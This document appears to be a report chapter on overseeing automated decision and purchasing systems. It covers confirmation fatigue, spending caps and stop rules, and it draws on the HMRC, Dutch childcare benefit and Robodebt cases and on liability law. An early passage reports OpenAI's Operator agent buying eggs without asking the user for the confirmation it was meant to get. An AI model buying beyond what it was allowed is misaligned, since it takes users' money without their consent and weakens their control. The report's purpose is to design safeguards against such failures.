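Asking the user to confirm each purchase is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people get used to saying yes. The best evidence comes from software development. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

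Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had switched from approving each step to watching the work. Like a low override rate, the 93% alone doesn't show whether people notice bad requests. Payment services could test this by planting errors, such as a wrong quantity in a basket, and cancelling the order before any money moves.

The agent may also buy without requesting the confirmation it is meant to get. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him. The loss was trivial, but a $20 limit at the payment service would have prevented it.

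Confirmation works better when it is rare. An agent could ask before it pays a new seller, starts a subscription or buys something that can't be returned, and make routine purchases within the caps without asking. Many people still want close control. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* describes a survey of more than 4,000 US adults in which only about a third were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, and just 15% with one applying for credit.

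### 200 purchases of £49

Suppose a firm requires approval for any purchase over £50. Its agent misreads a stock list and buys the same £49 part 200 times in one day. None of the purchases needs approval, and the firm spends £9,800.

With a daily cap of £500, the agent can make ten purchases, totalling £490. The payment service refuses the eleventh because it would bring the total to £539.

| Control | Purchases that day | Money spent |
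|---|---|---|
| Approval above £50 | 200 | £9,800 |
| Approval above £50 and a daily cap of £500 | 10 | £490 |
| Approval above £50 and no more than three purchases a day from one seller | 3 | £147 |

If the agent starts again each morning, a daily cap only slows its spending. At ten purchases a day, it would still spend the full £9,800 in 20 days. The firm also needs a monthly cap, or a rule that the agent stays off after reaching a limit until someone has reviewed its purchases.

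The cap must also count orders that are still going through. After nine purchases, the agent has spent £441 and has £59 left. If ten copies of the agent check the balance at the same moment, the £59 is enough for each to order one more part, and together they take the total to £931. To prevent this, the payment service can set the money aside when an agent places an order and release it if the order fails. Similarly, the position limits Knight set for some trading groups did not count open orders.

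All the firm's agents and cards need to share one spending limit, or an agent that reaches the limit on one card can continue on another. The firm can base this limit on normal spending. If its agents together usually spend £200 a day and have never needed more than £420, a daily limit of £500 will rarely interrupt them.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Payment law usually depends on whether the customer authorised a payment, which is hard to settle when an agent chose what to buy. Consumer Reports writes that the old questions about consent and liability "don't have ready answers" for agents.

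In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. That limit would probably protect a customer if a thief hijacked their agent. It probably wouldn't help a customer whose agent bought the wrong shoes, because the customer had authorised it to buy shoes. That customer would have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

A purchase outside the mandate is harder to classify as authorized or unauthorized. The signed limit is good evidence that the customer never agreed to the payment, but the bank could argue that the customer chose to give the agent access to the card.

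Businesses have less protection than consumers. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person knew about it. A firm whose software orders 200 parts may therefore have to pay for all of them unless the supplier agrees to take them back.

Until the law is clearer, customers can look for a provider whose contract promises to refund anything its agent buys outside the mandate. A provider that has to pay for those purchases has a good reason to make sure the caps work.

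## Noticing failure, stopping the system and paying for the harm

A system can wrongly refuse loans or benefits for years without reaching any limit like the spending cap that stops a purchasing agent. Its deployer therefore needs other signs of failure and someone with the power to act on them.

### Signals that arrive early

| Signal | What a fault might look like | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
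| Calls and complaints | Calls per open case double in two weeks | People who never received the letter don't call |
| Precision | The share of correct flags falls from 54% to 38% | Some cases take months to settle |
| Override rate | Reviewers reject 6% of recommendations instead of 2% | Tired reviewers may approve a worse system at the usual rate |
| Overturn rate | Successful appeals rise from 20 a month to 60 | Appeals arrive weeks after the decision |
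| Volume | Flags jump from 300 a week to 900 | Wrong flags can replace correct ones without changing the total |

A rise in calls was the earliest warning of problems with HMRC's Child Benefit checks. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC handled calls equal to 4% of its active enquiries in the week of 15 September 2025. The figure was 13% two weeks later and 19% by early November. In mid-October HMRC saw that it needed to act, and it stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. If it had stopped after the first week at 13%, about 14,200 of the families who lost their payments, or 60%, would have kept them.

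HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases, and dividing calls by active enquiries allows for that. But the ratio had already reached 10% in August, then fell when HMRC sharply increased the number of new cases. Many of the new families had probably not yet had time to call. A better measure would count how many recipients of each week's letters call within 14 days.

HMRC saw no rise in complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, but the checks affected only about 0.3% of the families who receive it. A deployer should count complaints separately for each system.

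### A rule for pausing

US bank guidance suggests that banks compare a model's results with performance thresholds they set themselves. A simple stop rule needs a planned error rate, a sample size and a limit.

Suppose a deployer expects 10% of its flags to be wrong. Each week, staff fully investigate 100 flags chosen at random, and the system pauses if 17 or more are wrong. If p is the true error rate, the chance of a pause in any week is:

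P(pause) = Σ C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 17 to 100

| True error rate | Chance of a pause in one week | Chance of a pause within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as planned) | 2% | 8% |
| 15% | 33% | 80% |
| 20% | 81% | More than 99% |
| 25% | 98% | More than 99% |

A 2% chance of an unnecessary pause each week means about one such pause a year. Pausing at 15 wrong flags would catch a 20% error rate in the first week 92% of the time, but would stop a sound system about four times a year. The right limit depends on how much harm a wrong flag does compared with a short pause.

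The weekly rule is least likely to catch a small increase in errors. The deployer can add a second rule that pauses the system if at least 53 of the last 400 sampled flags were wrong. Over four weeks, this rule has about an 85% chance of catching a 15% error rate and a 2% chance of pausing a system that is working properly.

The rule works only if staff can quickly tell whether a flag is wrong. HMRC took months to settle many cases, but it could have checked payroll records within days. Those records eventually cleared 22% of the families it had suspended. At that rate, a random sample of 100 suspended families would include at least 17 such families about nine times in ten, so the rule would probably have paused the scheme in its first week.

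Before launch, the deployer should set the rule for when to stop the system, because after launch the people running the system have reasons to dismiss 18 wrong flags in a week as bad luck.

### Who can stop it

Nobody at HMRC was responsible for the whole scheme, so it was unclear whose job it was to stop it. A deployer should name one senior owner for each system, and a deputy to cover whenever the owner is off duty. The system should pause automatically when it reaches the limit in the stop rule. For signals that need judgement, managers of the call centre, the reviewers and the appeals team should each be able to pause it for two days without permission. Only the owner should be able to restart it, after someone outside the team has confirmed the cause and the repair.

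The Federal Reserve likewise says that experts who challenge a bank's models need the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change", as well as expertise and independence.

A pause has to cover the cases already under way. When HMRC stopped opening enquiries, thousands of families were still without payments, and HMRC took until mid-November to restore payments to 5,327 of them through the payroll check. The deployer should decide in advance what happens to open cases. A benefits agency can resume payments and stop collecting disputed debts. A bank may need to keep some fraud freezes in place while staff check them, starting with accounts that receive wages.

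Managers may hesitate to pause a system because some wrong payments would continue. In its busiest week, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries. If 38% of those claimants were ineligible, delaying the enquiries by a week would have cost about £54,000 at the rate for a first child, a tiny fraction of what the rollout saved.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and reclaims it from parents who turn out not to qualify. For more than a decade it wrongly demanded large repayments from tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters.

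From 2013, a self-learning risk model scored applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign parents living lawfully in the country could also qualify, so the administration did not need this indicator to judge risk. The authority called its use discriminatory and fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021 for this and other uses of nationality data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials received no explanation for the high scores.

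Parents could come under investigation without being selected by the model. Officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents because their childminding agency was under suspicion. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but it would not have protected parents from what happened after they were selected.

Officials applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a parent received €12,000 in a year but could prove paying only €800 of a required €1,000 contribution to the childcare bill, the administration could reclaim the full €12,000. It also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which generally barred them from an affordable payment plan.

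The debts grew as officials recovered them from other benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes how the administration reclaimed childcare benefit from a mother for eight separate years. It took part of the money from her housing, health care and child benefits, which left the family in serious financial need. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to her children as well, because the state should have foreseen the effect on them. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that other children cannot automatically rely on the ruling.

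The repair scheme's own criteria also point to what happened after the flag. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five signs that officials were biased against a parent:

- They stopped the benefit without assessing the parent individually.
- They demanded too many documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They did not ask for information they could see was missing.
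- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

A reviewer with time and authority could have prevented all five, whatever software had chosen the case.

#### Why nobody acted on the warnings

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly towards parents in one large investigation and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, criticised the same investigation that August and also called for compensation.

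Palmen's memo concerned how officials had treated particular families. She could advise, but had no power to stop the recoveries. Managers had an argument for continuing, since the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and ministers and members of parliament had demanded a tougher approach after organised gangs defrauded the benefits system in 2013. But the court's support for the rule did not mean it approved of every investigation.

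A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The government resigned the following month. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the repair scheme.

#### A repair scheme that cannot keep up

By the end of 2025, the repair scheme had recognised 43,753 victims and cost about €6.9 billion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers to the lower house of parliament. The government has made €11.6 billion available. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average payment after a full assessment is about €40,400. These payments total just over €1.7 billion. The scheme also pays for further losses, debt relief, practical support and help for children.

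A quick first test was supposed to get money to parents sooner. It rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims. The quick test may still have been the right choice, but only because every parent also got the full assessment afterwards.

By the end of 2025, judges had also ordered the scheme 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those dates (79%). The state may have to pay a penalty when a decision is late. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the Council of State concluded in June 2026 that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive.

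Most of the remaining work concerns parents whose losses went beyond the standard payment, such as those who lost a home or a business. More than 20,000 had applied by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000. The committee that first handled these claims would have needed another 10 to 20 years, so the government is moving parents to two faster routes. One offers standard amounts for common kinds of loss. The other is a foundation that settles about 300 claims a month and needs to reach at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

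The government wants to finish the financial repair by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government is likely to miss that date and that each year of delay costs about €200 million.

### What repair has paid elsewhere

The other schemes differ widely in what they paid and how long people waited.

| Scheme | Compensation | People | Average | Time from launch |
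|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, first settlement | A$112 million | About 400,000 | A$280 | 7 years to payment |
| Robodebt, second settlement | A$475 million | About 125,000 | A$3,800 | 11 to 13 years to payment |
| Michigan's MiDAS | US$20 million | Roughly 3,000 | US$6,700 | 9 years to agreement |
| HMRC's travel-data checks | £3,200 | 51 | £63 | Less than a year |

The first Robodebt settlement, agreed in November 2020, also returned A$751 million the government had unlawfully collected. The Conversation describes the A$112 million as interest on that money. People therefore got back what they had lost, with little or nothing for their distress. Lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission's findings, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay the further A$475 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4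 billion, above the A$1.73 billion in debts the scheme had raised.

Only people who registered by May 2026 can share in the second settlement. The 125,000 claimants equal about 29% of the roughly 433,000 people against whom Robodebt raised debts. Some of the others may not have been eligible, but some will have moved, missed the notice or wanted no further contact with the agency.

Michigan agreed to its settlement in October 2022, after the state's highest court ruled that people could claim damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The average in the table is before legal fees. The settlement covered far fewer people than the roughly 34,000 whose fully automated fraud findings the agency had reversed.

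HMRC cites its low compensation bill and the small number of complaints as signs that the effect on claimants was limited. Most eligible families got their payments back within months, so they lost much less than the Dutch parents. But HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and the 51 it paid are less than 0.4% of the eligible families whose payments it suspended. A flat £50 for each of the roughly 14,200 families cleared by April 2026 would have cost about £710,000, or 1.2% of the rollout's estimated savings.

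Flat payments are quick, but they overpay some people and underpay others. Individual assessments are more accurate but slow. Robodebt's second settlement lets claimants choose either kind of payment. Services Australia says the administrator expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, more than a year before the first individually assessed payments. Running the settlement may cost up to A$60 million, or about A$480 per claimant. For most failures, a deployer can pay everyone a modest fixed sum straight away, without making them apply, and let those with larger losses claim the difference.

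### Finding everyone the system harmed

A deployer can pay people without an application only if it knows who they are. For each decision, it needs to keep:

- the data the system used, and where it came from
- the version of the software or rule, with its cut-off
- the output, the action, and who approved it
- each letter and form it sent, and any reply
- everyone outside the organisation who received the result
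- any later correction, with the dates when payments stopped and restarted.

HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore payments. It also could not say how many families had received the untested 73-question form, because it could not easily extract the data. If it had wanted to apologise only to those families, it would have had to search for them.

In the Netherlands, incomplete records have led to a dispute over whether the state compensated the right people. Some parents qualified because the benefits office could not show that it had written to them before stopping their benefit. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, relying partly on old mailing records, reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Palmen rejects that conclusion, arguing that the records show that a standard letter went out but not whether or how the parent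 responded. Settling the question would mean assessing every parent again, which she refuses to do because it would cause more delay and distress.

Both positions have some merit. Taxpayers have an interest in knowing whether billions of euros went to the right people, but the state promised recognised parents that they would not have to repay. The state's own poor records caused the uncertainty, and a log of letters and replies would have cost little compared with the billions paid out.

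Records also have to be easy to use. In 2025 the Dutch scheme took an average of 91 days to redact and supply a parent's file, which could run to more than a thousand pages. By March 2026 it had cut the average to 45 days.

A deployer can test its records with a drill. Someone invents a fault, such as "version 3.2 counted some missed payments twice between 4 March and 19 June", and staff have one day to list every affected customer, what each lost and how to reach them. If staff find 610 of the 640 people a manual search identifies, the records would leave out about 5% of those owed money. Privacy law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data, so the deployer should base the retention period on how long people have to bring a claim, and restrict access to the records during that time.

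### Who pays

#### The firm that uses the system

The deployer usually has to answer to the affected person first, even when it blames the software. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

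Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It also rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

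Air Canada, not Moffatt, chose to use the chatbot and could have tested it. The airline still had a reasonable point that it had published the right answer, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

#### The vendor

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether people can also sue the company that supplied the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

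In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly handed part of their hiring decisions to its software. Law and the Workplace's *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage* (2025) explains that Mobley does not claim Workday was his prospective employer. In May 2025 Lin allowed him to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. He had met a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), and the ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminate. KCCR's *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* reports that applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join.

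The latest ruling found for this report is from June 2026. Lin let some claims under California law go ahead but held that the law did not cover Workday's screening of people outside the state for jobs outside the state, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

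Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records Workday's objection that the group would combine millions of very different workers and countless employers. Employers choose their own requirements, so the same tool may treat applicants fairly at one company and unfairly at another. Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice merely because it has an unequal effect. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view.

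Employers can reply that they cannot inspect a vendor's model or see its results at other companies. A vendor whose tool has screened millions of applicants may easily spot a fault that an employer with 50 applicants would miss. It makes sense for the vendor to pay for faults in the model and for the employer to pay for a bad cut-off, a careless review or a use the vendor warned against, though many failures involve mistakes by both.

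Contracts often limit how much a vendor must pay for harm its software causes. Suppose a lender pays a vendor £100,000 a year, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If a fault in the model costs 5,000 customers £400 each, the total is £2 million, and the lender has to pay £1.9 million of it even though the vendor caused the fault. The vendor can fairly say that it could not offer the software at that price with unlimited liability. The lender should at least negotiate a higher limit for faults in the model, the right to see test results, and a duty on the vendor to report errors that other customers find.

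#### What the EU's new product law covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own. A wrongly refused loan or a stopped benefit therefore falls outside it. Someone who develops clinical depression after a false accusation of fraud might have a claim, but would have to link the illness to a defect in the software.

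The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. People who lose money have to rely on national law or on the GDPR, which gives a right to compensation when an organisation causes damage by breaching the regulation. GDPR claims are normally against the deployer, because it decides how to use the data.

#### The insurer

Insurance can ensure there is money to pay victims, but a deployer's existing policy may not cover the software. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Insurers have reason to be cautious, because one faulty model can produce thousands of claims at once, whereas individual clerks' mistakes are spread over time.

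Some insurers sell policies that pay when an AI system performs worse than an agreed level. To price a policy, the insurer needs a measured error rate, which the weekly sample of 100 flags can supply. But if the deployer kept the system running after a sample showed 17 wrong flags, the insurer may use the same records to argue that the deployer knew about the fault, and refuse to pay.
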